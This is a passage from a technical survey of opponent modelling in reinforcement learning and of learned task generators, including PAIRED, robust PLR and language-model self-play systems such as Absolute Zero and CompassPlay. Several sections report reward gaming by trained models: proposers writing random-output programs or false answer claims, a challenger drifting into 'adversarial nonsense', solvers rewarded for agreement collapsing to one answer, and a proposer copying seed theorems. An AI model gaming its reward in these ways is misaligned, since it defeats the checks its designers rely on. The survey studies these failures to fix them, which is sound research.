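As with the language models that Zhu and colleagues probed, a probe that predicts correctly on episodes held out from its training shows only that the network's activations contain the information. Finding out whether the network's training put the information there, and whether the network uses it, requires further tests.

Even before training, a recurrent network mixes everything it observes into its memory, and a fast partner leaves different traces from a slow one. A comparison with random numbers does not rule this out. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a stricter control. A recurrent network was trained to predict an agent's own future rewards, and a probe was then trained to identify the agent's opponent from that network. The same probe was also trained on an identical network with random weights.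 The probe did better on the trained network in all three games, and in a simplified poker game it was close to chance on the random one. In Overcooked, the comparison between agents partly controls for this, since all three had memory. However, a learner that assigns tasks also brings about different episodes, so its memory records different events.

A probe can also succeed through its own capacity to fit patterns. To check for this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, recommends training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time with the true labels and 50 per cent with random ones, its *selectivity* is 30 percentage points. Low selectivity means that the probe may be fitting patterns in this way.

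To test whether a network uses the information, researchers can remove it. Suppose *h* is the state of the memory and *w* is the list of weights that the probe has learned. Removing the part of *h* that lies along *w* gives

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 1), the probe's weighted sum is 4. The formula subtracts (2, 2), leaving (1, −1), whose weighted sum is 0. The sum becomes 0 for every state of the memory, so this probe can no longer distinguish fast partners from slow ones. If the learner then assigns tasks badly, it was probably relying on the information. If its assignments don't change, it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Alternatively, researchers can copy the part of the memory along *w* from an episode with one partner into an episode with another, and check whether the learner's assignments change.

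Mon-Williams and colleagues ran neither test. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) intervened on a recurrent agent that had learned a box-pushing puzzle from reward alone. Probes trained on the agent's internal representations were far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board at predicting where it would later push each box. When the researchers changed these representations, the agent formed and carried out different plans. The puzzle involved no other agent, but the same procedure would work for representations of a partner.

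A model can hold information about its opponent and still make little use of it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open language models play repeated two-move games against opponents with fixed strategies. Linear probes could recover an opponent's strategy from the models' activations. Shifting the activations towards a different strategy moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Choosing the best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own choices in about 95 per cent of games. The strategy is close to a count of past moves, and a probe trained on the raw game record recovered it nearly as well. In terms of the maze example, the models had a fairly good distribution model but used it poorly.

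Low probe accuracy needs to be interpreted as carefully as high accuracy. The probes in Overcooked were linear, so the agent without influence may have stored its partners' speeds in a form that linear probes could not detect.

### When a model of the opponent pays

An ordinary learner has a reason to form an opponent model only if the model would raise its return. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) measured the effect on return by comparing an agent that has a built-in opponent model with one that doesn't. Two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid with walls, and each sees only nearby squares, up to two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog. One map has five pieces of food close together, and the other has seven scattered behind walls.

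The opponent model takes the learner's recent observations and estimates, for each square of the grid, the probability that the opponent is heading there. The researchers train it to predict where the opponent will next collect food, using labels they add after the game ends. The learner's Q-network receives these probabilities as an extra layer of its grid input.

When the researchers trained both networks from scratch together, the Q-network learned to ignore the opponent model's predictions while they were still noise, and did not start using them later. They therefore trained the opponent model first, on games between scripted players. The same problem may arise in learners that have to build their own model of another agent. If a half-formed model is useless, the rest of the network does not learn to use it, and reward then does little to improve it.

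Since the maps are symmetric, two equally good players should each get half the food, which Petran and Edelkamp call the game value. On the scattered map, the agent with the opponent model got 95 per cent of this value in thick fog and 99.9 per cent in thin fog, while the plain agent got 77 to 88 per cent. In these runs, the training rule used the next three rewards to correct each estimate. When the rule used only the next reward, the plain agent often failed to learn, but the agent with the model never did. All three of the plain agent's runs on the scattered map in thin fog ended at 37 to 46 per cent of the game value.

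On the map with food close together, the model added at most 0.23 pieces of food per game against the training opponent in cases where the plain agent had learned successfully. A player that loses one piece has another nearby, so knowing where the opponent is going helps little.

Petran and Edelkamp then took trained agents and set every probability in the opponent model's output to zero. The table shows the advantage over the plain agent, in pieces of food per game, on the scattered map with the more reliable training rule. The agents had trained only against the first opponent, which goes for the nearest food. The second opponent picks a piece at random and sticks with it.

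| Opponent | Fog | Advantage with the model | Advantage with the model blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-food forager | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Nearest-food forager | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random-choice forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random-choice forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage carried over to the second forager. The opponent model had already seen that forager in its preliminary training, so only the learner's way of using the predictions transferred to a new opponent. Blanking the predictions removed the whole advantage in most cases and lowered performance most in thick fog, where the learner could see least.

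With the less reliable training rule, the agent kept an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 pieces on the scattered map even when its predictions were blanked, so the model had mainly helped it learn at all. This benefit may not have come from predicting goals, because the predictions also summarise past observations that the plain agent never received. All the figures come from three training runs per setting. Agents may also play badly with blanked predictions partly because they have never seen a blank map.

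### An opponent whose aim is the learner

The tracker in the table sees the whole grid. It goes to the food nearest the learner that it can still reach first, and waits there. The advantage almost disappears against this opponent. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the learner may not know where a forager is heading, but the tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows.

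A task generator that is rewarded for the student's failures is in a similar position to the tracker. In the maze example, the hostile designer puts the exit in the arm that the student is less likely to enter. Once the student knows this rule, it needs only its own probability of going left to predict where the exit is. Unlike the coin collectors, who had to infer their partner's colour, the student has no hidden preference to infer. By this argument, a student that can predict its own choices well would gain little from continually updating an estimate of the generator's goal.

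A student in a maze may have less information about itself, however, than the learner on the grid, which receives its own position as an input. The student receives no list of the levels it tends to fail. A generator that seeks high regret also takes into account the best achievable return, which the student can't normally observe. The student might therefore learn something about its own weaknesses from the levels.

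The experiment also does not clearly support the explanation. The opponent model had trained only on games between the two foragers, so it may have failed partly because the tracker was unfamiliar. In thick fog, the agent still did worse against the tracker, by 0.37 pieces per game, when its predictions were blanked. An opponent's goal does not reveal its position, and Petran and Edelkamp suggest that the predictions helped the agent anticipate the tracker's approach.

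### Five conditions

An older experiment is relevant to several of the conditions. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) studied three agents without memory that had to spread out over three landmarks. Probes on an agent's first hidden layer predicted another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, better than probes on its observations and well above the one in three expected by chance. But chance is a low baseline here, because if the agents spread out, a probe that could read only an agent's own destination would still be right about half the time for each of the others.

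The agents had also come to rely on their usual partners' habits. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99 per cent of the successful episodes. When two scripted partners left it a different landmark, the group covered all three in at most 5 per cent of episodes. Each partner always appeared in the same place in an agent's list of observations, so the agent could learn that partner's habit without watching its actions. Matiisen and colleagues then shuffled the order of the partners in the list before each episode, and the agents did about as well with scripted partners as with each other.

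Together with the experiments above, this suggests five conditions under which an ordinary learner comes to model another agent:

1. **Memory: measured, for performance.** Without it, the cooks delivered less soup. An agent can do without memory if its current view already shows what it needs, as it partly did for the agents with the landmarks.
2. **Variety among the agents met: measured.** Cooks trained with one partner delivered less soup, and probes read less about their partners from their memory.
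3. **Identity not given away: measured for behaviour, inferred for representation.** Shuffling helped with unfamiliar partners, and Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when they were told whom they faced. That a learner also stores less about a partner whose identity it is given is an inference.
4. **Relevance to reward: measured for the value of a model, largely inferred for whether one forms.** An opponent model earned little where food was plentiful. The main evidence that learners fail to form one in such cases is the remark about faster cooks, which comes without figures.
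5. **Influence over the other agent: measured as a help, inferred as a separate cause.** Probes did worst on cooks that could not assign tasks, but those cooks also had less use for the information. The blind cooks adapted to their partners without assigning tasks, so influence of that kind does not seem to be necessary.

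## How do learned environment adversaries train their students?

Whether a student meets these conditions depends on what it can see, whether its memory lasts, and what its generator is rewarded for. A *learned environment adversary* is a generator that learns alongside its student and is rewarded based on the student's performance. Much of the later work builds on PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues.

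### Three learners and a maze

PAIRED trains the student, called the protagonist, together with two other learners. The adversary builds levels, and the antagonist plays the same levels as the protagonist. In the maze experiments, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the starting position, then the goal, then up to 50 walls one at a time. It sees the whole grid as it builds, along with some random numbers that help it vary its designs.
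2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times. Each sees a five-by-five patch of the maze and the direction it is facing, and neither sees the other.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. All three update their weights. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

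Nobody knows the best achievable return on a level, so the antagonist's return stands in for it. Suppose the adversary is choosing among three levels:

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

An adversary that minimises the protagonist's return picks the walled-in goal, where the protagonist learns nothing because every action earns 0, whereas one that maximises regret picks the corridor. Once the protagonist learns to earn 0.75 there, the regret drops to 0.05 and the adversary has to find another environment.

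The first adversary can do as well as possible without learning anything about its student, because a walled-in goal defeats every student, but the second adversary's choice changes with the protagonist's abilities.

Maximising regret also tends to keep levels no harder than they need to be. An agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and one that fails receives 0. If the protagonist fails on two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 25 of the 250 allowed steps and the other in 125, the antagonist receives 0.91 and 0.55. Regret is therefore higher on the easier maze, so the adversary gets more reward for proposing it.

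Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels and with an adversary that minimised the protagonist's return. On a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had seen in training, PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials. Students of the minimising adversary reached it in 10 per cent, and those trained on random levels never did. On a second hard maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18 per cent of trials, and neither of the other groups ever did. In another experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. A minimising adversary at full strength drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

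Dennis and colleagues found that the protagonist and antagonist learned to solve longer mazes when each maximised its own return than when they trained on regret. They suspect that regret is too noisy a signal because it depends on the other agent's results, which neither student can observe. For the tests on unseen mazes, however, they used students trained on regret. These protagonists lost a little reward at every step in proportion to the antagonist's best return, so their reward contained information about the antagonist that was missing from their observations.

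### What the equilibrium guarantees

PAIRED comes with a theorem about the case where training settles into a Nash equilibrium among the three learners. The theorem also assumes that the adversary and the antagonist could not gain even by changing their policies together. These two then act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the protagonist has a *minimax regret* policy, meaning that its highest regret on any level is as low as any policy can achieve.

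An example from Dennis and colleagues shows why this is desirable. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels, where 75 or more counts as success. Five other policies, the specialists, each score 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Training on random levels favours a specialist, because its average score is 80 and the steady policy's is 75. But a specialist's worst regret is 100, since the other specialists score 100 on the level where it scores 0, while the steady policy's worst regret is only 25.

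 The steady policy's worst regret is only 25, so minimax regret selects the policy that never fails.

Dennis and colleagues prove that this holds whenever some policy succeeds on every solvable level and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread within each group. Their own maze task does not meet this condition, because the reward for a success can range from 0.1 to almost 1, while the reward for a failure is 0.

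If the adversary and the antagonist cannot coordinate, there is only a weaker guarantee that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could always have copied the antagonist's policy. The protagonist can meet this guarantee and still perform poorly if the antagonist does. Two variants ruled out this coordination by having no fixed antagonist, and they did worse in the mazes. None of the theorems shows that training reaches an equilibrium.

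### Replayed levels and steadier adversaries

PAIRED's adversary changes only through gradient updates, so it is slow to adapt to a student that is also changing. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that a generator does not need a learned adversary. Its program draws levels at random, estimates the student's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest regret. It then alternates between testing new random levels and replaying stored ones. Without an antagonist for comparison, the program can estimate regret as the highest return the student has ever had on a level minus the return the student now expects.

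In the version they recommend, robust PLR (for "prioritized level replay"), the student updates its weights only on replayed levels. Discarding the experience from new levels looks wasteful, but Jiang and colleagues justify it with a bound. Suppose a share *p* of the training levels comes from a source that maximises regret and the rest are random. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible value by at most

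2 × (range of possible returns) × (1 − p)

If returns are between 0 and 1 and *p* is 0.9, the excess is at most 0.2. If *p* is 0.5, the bound is 1, which adds no guarantee because regret cannot exceed 1. Training only on replayed levels sets *p* to 1 and removes the excess.

In the mazes, students trained this way for 250 million steps did better than PAIRED's after 3 billion. They learned roughly to keep a wall on their right, which works in many mazes regardless of who built them. On a car-racing task, robust PLR beat the version of PLR that trains on every level, with half as many gradient updates. Jiang and colleagues also used PAIRED's adversary to supply the levels for replay. On 20 Formula One circuits, this combination did better than PAIRED alone but worse than training on random tracks.

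PAIRED failed badly at car racing, and Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks then became simpler, because simple tracks were enough to keep the regret high. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same levels. In the mazes, the adversary instead settled too early on a narrow range of designs.

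Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. An *entropy bonus* rewards the learners for varying their choices. *Behavioural cloning* penalises the protagonist when its action probabilities differ from the antagonist's, so it learns partly by imitation. The table shows the average share of attempts solved across 12 unseen mazes, after training on mazes with at most 25 walls.

| Method | Share solved |
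|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with cloning | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 |

The best combination depended on the task. In car racing, PAIRED beat robust PLR when the protagonist and the antagonist cloned each other's behaviour and both had the entropy bonus. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. A learned adversary can therefore compete with replay, but only after tuning for the environment.

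### Alice and Bob

An older design makes sure that a task is possible by having the generator do it first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies called Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the environment for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. The method therefore needs an environment that an agent can reverse or a program can reset. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are, up to a scaling factor,

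Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −t_B

If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps Alice left unused. With a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns 25 − 5 = 20 for a task that she completes in 5 steps and Bob fails, but only 16 − 14 = 2 if it takes her 14 steps. She therefore earns the most by setting the task she can complete fastest among those Bob cannot complete, much as PAIRED's adversary earns more for the easier of two mazes that the protagonist cannot solve.

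Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, at equilibrium, Bob takes the shortest route from any state to any other and Alice gets no reward. If Bob were slow on some task, Alice could get reward by setting it, and Bob could increase his own reward by getting faster. The argument assumes a finite environment with deterministic transitions, starting states that cover the whole environment, and policies stored as tables.

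In a test in a simple hallway, Bob learned quickly at first when Alice moved at random, but he later stagnated because random movement rarely produces a long journey. When Alice learned too, the tasks grew harder as Bob improved.

### Language models that set their own problems

In language-model self-play, the generator is usually called the proposer or challenger and the student the solver. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, uses one model for both roles. The proposer writes problems about short Python programs, such as predicting a program's output, and the solver attempts each one several times. Running the code shows which answers are right. *CompassPlay* (2026), which builds on this system, gives the proposer's reward in terms of the solver's success rate *s*:

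reward = 1 − s, if s is above 0 and below 1

The proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, and 0.5 if it succeeds in four. The proposer earns no such reward for tasks that the solver always or never solves.

This is in effect PAIRED's regret estimate, with the solver also serving as the antagonist. If at least one attempt succeeds, the solver's best return is 1 and its average is *s*, so the estimate is 1 − *s*. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the estimate is 0. One success is also evidence that the task is possible, provided the answer check is sound.

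Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied the idea to open-ended instructions, where no program can check the answer. A reward model, a network trained to score responses, grades the solver, and the challenger earns the negative of the average grade. This reward has no exception for impossible tasks, so the challenger could maximise it with queries that no solver can answer well. Its best strategy would then not depend on the solver, as with the adversary that walls in the goal. After 1,000 iterations, the challenger asked in one query for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

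Kuba and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, partly to stop the challenger from producing meaningless text. Some runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver also began to answer most queries in Python, whether or not that helped. To fix this, they had the original model grade each exchange for quality and added the grade to both players' rewards. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

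The measured benefit was modest. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained this way, won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with its original version. Two equal models would each win a third and tie the rest. The model won 40.1 per cent when trained without the quality grade, and 40.9 per cent when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions.

### How the loop collapses

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, asked whether such failures come from the reward or from the tasks that enter training. They trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself. A *gate* admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They switched the gate on and off and varied both rewards.

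The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. To rule out peculiarities of Python, the researchers repeated the experiment with a tiny arithmetic language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. The table gives accuracy after training; before training, it was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the tiny language.

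| Gate | Proposer measured against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

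Without the gate, in both languages, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. A solver that had to match the true output failed only in Python, where the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on chance or on quirks of how the computer displays numbers.

A proposer can also earn reward without adapting to its solver by writing programs with random outputs. No solver can reliably predict a random output, so under the reward formula the proposer can earn close to the maximum whatever the solver has learned. If the reward relies on the proposer's own claim about the correct answer, the proposer can also earn it with a false claim, because correct answers then count as wrong.

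When the solver was rewarded for agreement, giving the proposer the true output made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts more easily converged on a single answer.

A partly open gate was also harmful. When the gate let through 5 per cent of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems hardly moved. At 40 per cent, test accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004. With a strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's programs entered the pool late in the run, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored ones.

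Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their results support this for Python, but in the tiny language, a solver rewarded for correct answers and trained without a gate stayed near its starting accuracy. They tested only rewards based on difficulty and agreement, so their results don't show how the loop behaves when the proposer's reward depends on what the solver learns.

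### Rewarding a task for what the solver learns from it

Two tasks that the solver gets right half the time may differ greatly in what the solver learns from them. SOAR (Sundaram et al., 2026) measures this difference directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer with the gain in accuracy. Every task in the group receives the same reward, and every group requires additional training runs.

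*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, replaces these runs with an estimate. Let θ be the solver's parameters and L_ref(θ) its error on the reference problems. Let *g* be the gradient of the solver's error on a proposed task with a verified solution, so that a small learning step of size η on this task changes θ by −ηg. The value of the task is the resulting fall in the reference error:

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η g · g_ref

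Here g_ref is the gradient of the reference error. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the task also improves the solver on the reference problems.

This is closely related to LOLA's anticipated step. Both methods multiply a predicted change in another learner's parameters by the benefit of that change:

LOLA: gain ≈ Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁, with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

CompassPlay: gain ≈ Δθ · (−g_ref), with Δθ = −ηg

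A LOLA agent differentiates this gain with respect to its own parameters. CompassPlay instead bases a reward on it, and the proposer learns by trial and error which tasks earn more. The predicted step is also only an approximation, because it treats the solver as imitating verified solutions when the solver in fact learns by reinforcement learning. SOAR is closer to M-FOS's trial method, since it lets the other learner update and observes the result.

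CompassPlay also ignores the length of the gradients and rewards only their cosine, which measures how closely their directions agree. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with g_ref and a cosine of 0.6, while a task with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1. The cosine favours the second task because its gradient points in the same direction as g_ref, whereas the dot product would favour the first only because its gradient is longer. In single runs, the cosine gave about 2 to 3 points higher accuracy late in training.

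The main coding experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in both roles. The reference problems were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. On three coding benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.9 per cent with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and 58.4 per cent with CompassPlay. On five mathematics benchmarks, the figures were 47.7 and 50.4 per cent. These are averages over three runs, and the mathematics gain is about as large as the variation between CompassPlay's runs.

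CompassPlay used 95 GPU-hours per run, against 71 for the difficulty reward. When both were limited to 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. A single run that trained only the solver, with no reward for proposing, reached 48.0 per cent in mathematics, slightly more than the difficulty reward. SOAR finished below the untrained model, but that was one run of a reimplementation that differed from the original in five ways, so it is weak evidence about SOAR itself.

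### Copying the seed

The second experiment trained separate proposer and solver models on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Given a seed theorem that the solver had already proved, the proposer had to write a new one. This time the reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the seed.

The proposer learned to copy its seed theorems. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems closely matched their seeds, and many differed only in their names. Under the difficulty reward, the rate was below 1 per cent by iteration 40. A copy has almost the same proof as its seed, so the two gradients should agree closely whatever the solver's parameters are. The proposer therefore had a strategy that required no information about the solver, even though the reward was computed from the solver's learning.

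The fix was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the token overlap between the new theorem and the seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.9 scores 0.09, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.2 scores 0.4. Copying fell below 0.5 per cent between iterations 60 and 150.

With this correction, the solver matched the difficulty reward's final total of proved theorems using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. At iteration 150, it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. Novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so the gradient term contributed something. But each method was run only once, and a difference of 21 theorems could easily be chance.

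### What the generator knows and what the student sees

In CompassPlay and SOAR, the generator's training includes a model of how the student learns. CompassPlay predicts the student's next update from its parameters, and SOAR runs the update on a copy of the student. PAIRED and Absolute Zero use only the student's current performance. In all four, the designers supplied this information through the reward, whereas LOLA builds information about the opponent's learning into the update rule. The generator network itself may learn only which kinds of task earn reward.

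The students have no matching access to their generators. When one language model plays both roles, the same weights produce the tasks and the answers, so training the solver also changes the proposer, but the solver's prompt contains only the task. The table compares the designs, with "inferred" marking entries that follow from the set-up but aren't explicitly stated in the source.

| System | What the student observes | Does its memory span levels? | How fast the generator reacts |
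|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, mazes | A five-by-five patch of the maze and its own direction | Probably not (inferred); it has a recurrent memory for use within a level | Slowly, through gradient updates after each batch of levels |
| Robust PLR, mazes | Part of the maze | Probably not (inferred); it also has a recurrent memory | Quickly; each visit to a level changes that level's priority |
| Alice and Bob | The current state and the target state | No; the network has no memory | Gradually, through gradient updates |
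| Absolute Zero | The text of one task | No (inferred); each prompt holds a single task | One update of the shared weights per training step |
| Language Self-Play | The text of one query | No (inferred) | One update of the shared weights per training step |
| SOAR | The text of one task | No (inferred) | Slowly; each proposer update waits for several training runs |
| CompassPlay, coding | The text of one task | No (inferred) | One update of the shared weights per step, with a reward based on the solver's current parameters |
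| CompassPlay, Lean | The statement of one theorem | No (inferred) | One update of a separate proposer per iteration, with a reward based on the solver's current parameters |

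## What have students and generators been seen to learn about each other?

A student whose memory is reset after every level can't track how its generator reacts to it, but its weights can still encode which levels are common. That is enough for a distribution model, and the evidence that students learn one is much stronger than the evidence that they learn a reactive or an agent model.

### How training across many tasks produces a prior

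In *memory-based meta-learning*, each round of training resets the network's memory and gives the network a fixed number of steps on a randomly drawn task. The network is not told which task it has. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why such a network comes to act as if it held a *prior*, a probability for each possible task, and revised it by Bayes' rule.

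Suppose each task is a coin whose tosses the network has to predict. Half the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 10 per cent. In 1,000 tasks, about 500 begin with heads. Of these, 450 involve a coin that favours heads, which gives a second head 405 times, and 50 involve a coin that favours tails, which gives a second head 5 times. A first head is therefore followed by another in 410 cases out of 500, so a network trained to reduce its prediction error learns to predict heads with probability 0.82. Bayes' rule leads to the same number:

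P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task), summed over tasks

= 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The network never has to calculate the terms of this sum, because its training examples already occur in the right proportions. It does need memory, because without any, the best it could do is predict 0.5 every time.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the best strategy and that training finds it. It also assumes a fixed distribution of tasks. Ortega and colleagues concede that this assumption can be unrealistic, and a learned generator would violate it.

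*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough that the best possible behaviour can be calculated. In ten, a recurrent network predicted random draws, such as coin tosses. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown rewards, so it had to weigh trying both levers against pulling the one that had given more reward so far. Each task lasted 20 steps.

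The coin tasks show how a prior changes the best prediction. In one, every bias was equally likely, and the best prediction after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (h + 1) / (n + 2). In another, most coins favoured tails, and the best prediction is (h + 1) / (n + 6). The predicted probability of heads therefore starts at 1/2 in the first task and 1/6 in the second, and rises to 4/5 and 4/9 after three heads in a row. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as an optimal predictor, and in the lever tasks they earned almost the same rewards as an optimal player. Networks that saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

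Mikulik and colleagues also compared the network's internal states with those of an optimal agent. To predict coin flips optimally, an agent only has to store the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers fitted one mapping from the network's memory to these counts and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether a translated state produced the same output as the original. Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was not always accurate. The researchers suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same state, but may leave the network in two different ones.

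In the lever tasks, an untrained network's memory often matched the optimal agent's state about as well as a trained network's did, a problem that also affects probes of partner models. The match in outputs is therefore better evidence than the match in memory states.

The learned procedure also depends on its training conditions. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that every type of network tested became less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) still relies on the basic result to explain prompting. In its account, a good prompt helps a trained network infer which task it faces.

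Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning may not require separate tasks. In a long enough stream of data, a network with limited memory must keep returning to some of the same memory states. The source of the data may be in a different state each time, so each stretch between two returns works like a new task with its own hidden setting. They call this *spontaneous meta-learning* and warn that designers can't easily control what a network learns this way. Their argument covers only a source that is unaffected by what the learner does, so it doesn't extend to an adaptive generator.

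This kind of prior contains no information about where the tasks come from. A student would learn the same prior from a random generator as from a hostile designer if both produced the same levels with the same frequencies.

### Curricula that distort the prior

A curriculum favours levels that help the student learn, whether or not they are common where the student will later work. Suppose a reward there is on the left 80 per cent of the time, and the student must choose a side without seeing it. The curriculum puts the reward on the left only 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the student already tends to go left and can learn more from levels where this fails. The student learns to go right, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time in training. After training, going right succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, while going left would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

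Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Let τ be everything the student has observed and done so far in a level, and let θ be the level's settings. The real value of a policy π at that point is

V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) × V(π | τ, θ), summed over θ

where P is the real distribution of settings. During training, the curriculum's distribution takes the place of P. The shift is a problem if this changes which policy is best after some τ. If τ reveals the settings, both distributions give the true setting a probability of 1, and the shift does no harm. (This assumes that the curriculum never rules out a setting that really occurs.)

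Partial information about where the reward is can be enough to make the same policy best under both distributions. Suppose the student first hears a sound, which comes from the reward's side 90 per cent of the time. If the sound comes from the right, the real odds of left to right are 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or 4 to 9, so the student should go right. If it comes from the left, the curriculum's odds are 0.3 × 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.1, or 27 to 7, so the student should go left. Following the sound is therefore best under either distribution, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. But if the sound comes from the reward's side only 60 per cent of the time, the student should ignore it and always go left under the real distribution, or always go right under the curriculum's.

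A student has no reason to become more careful when it meets tasks from outside its curriculum. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. In a long task, later observations can correct a bad prior. For example, a coin predictor that starts out expecting mostly tails gives heads a probability of 0.42 after ten heads in twenty tosses. But in the left-or-right task, the student gets this kind of correction only after it has chosen.

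### Correcting the prior without giving up the curriculum

The simplest remedy is to draw the hidden settings from their real distribution and let the curriculum choose only the rest. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. In the example, the reward would be on the left in 80 per cent of training levels too. But the curriculum could then no longer give the student extra practice with rare conditions.

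Their own method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose all the settings but changes the outcomes from which the student learns. At each step, the program redraws the hidden settings from their real distribution, given what the student has observed so far. It simulates the student's action under the redrawn settings, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state. If the curriculum has put the reward on the right and the student goes right, the program redraws the reward's position, so the student gets the reward only 20 per cent of the time. This requires knowledge of the real distribution and a simulator that the program can set to any state.

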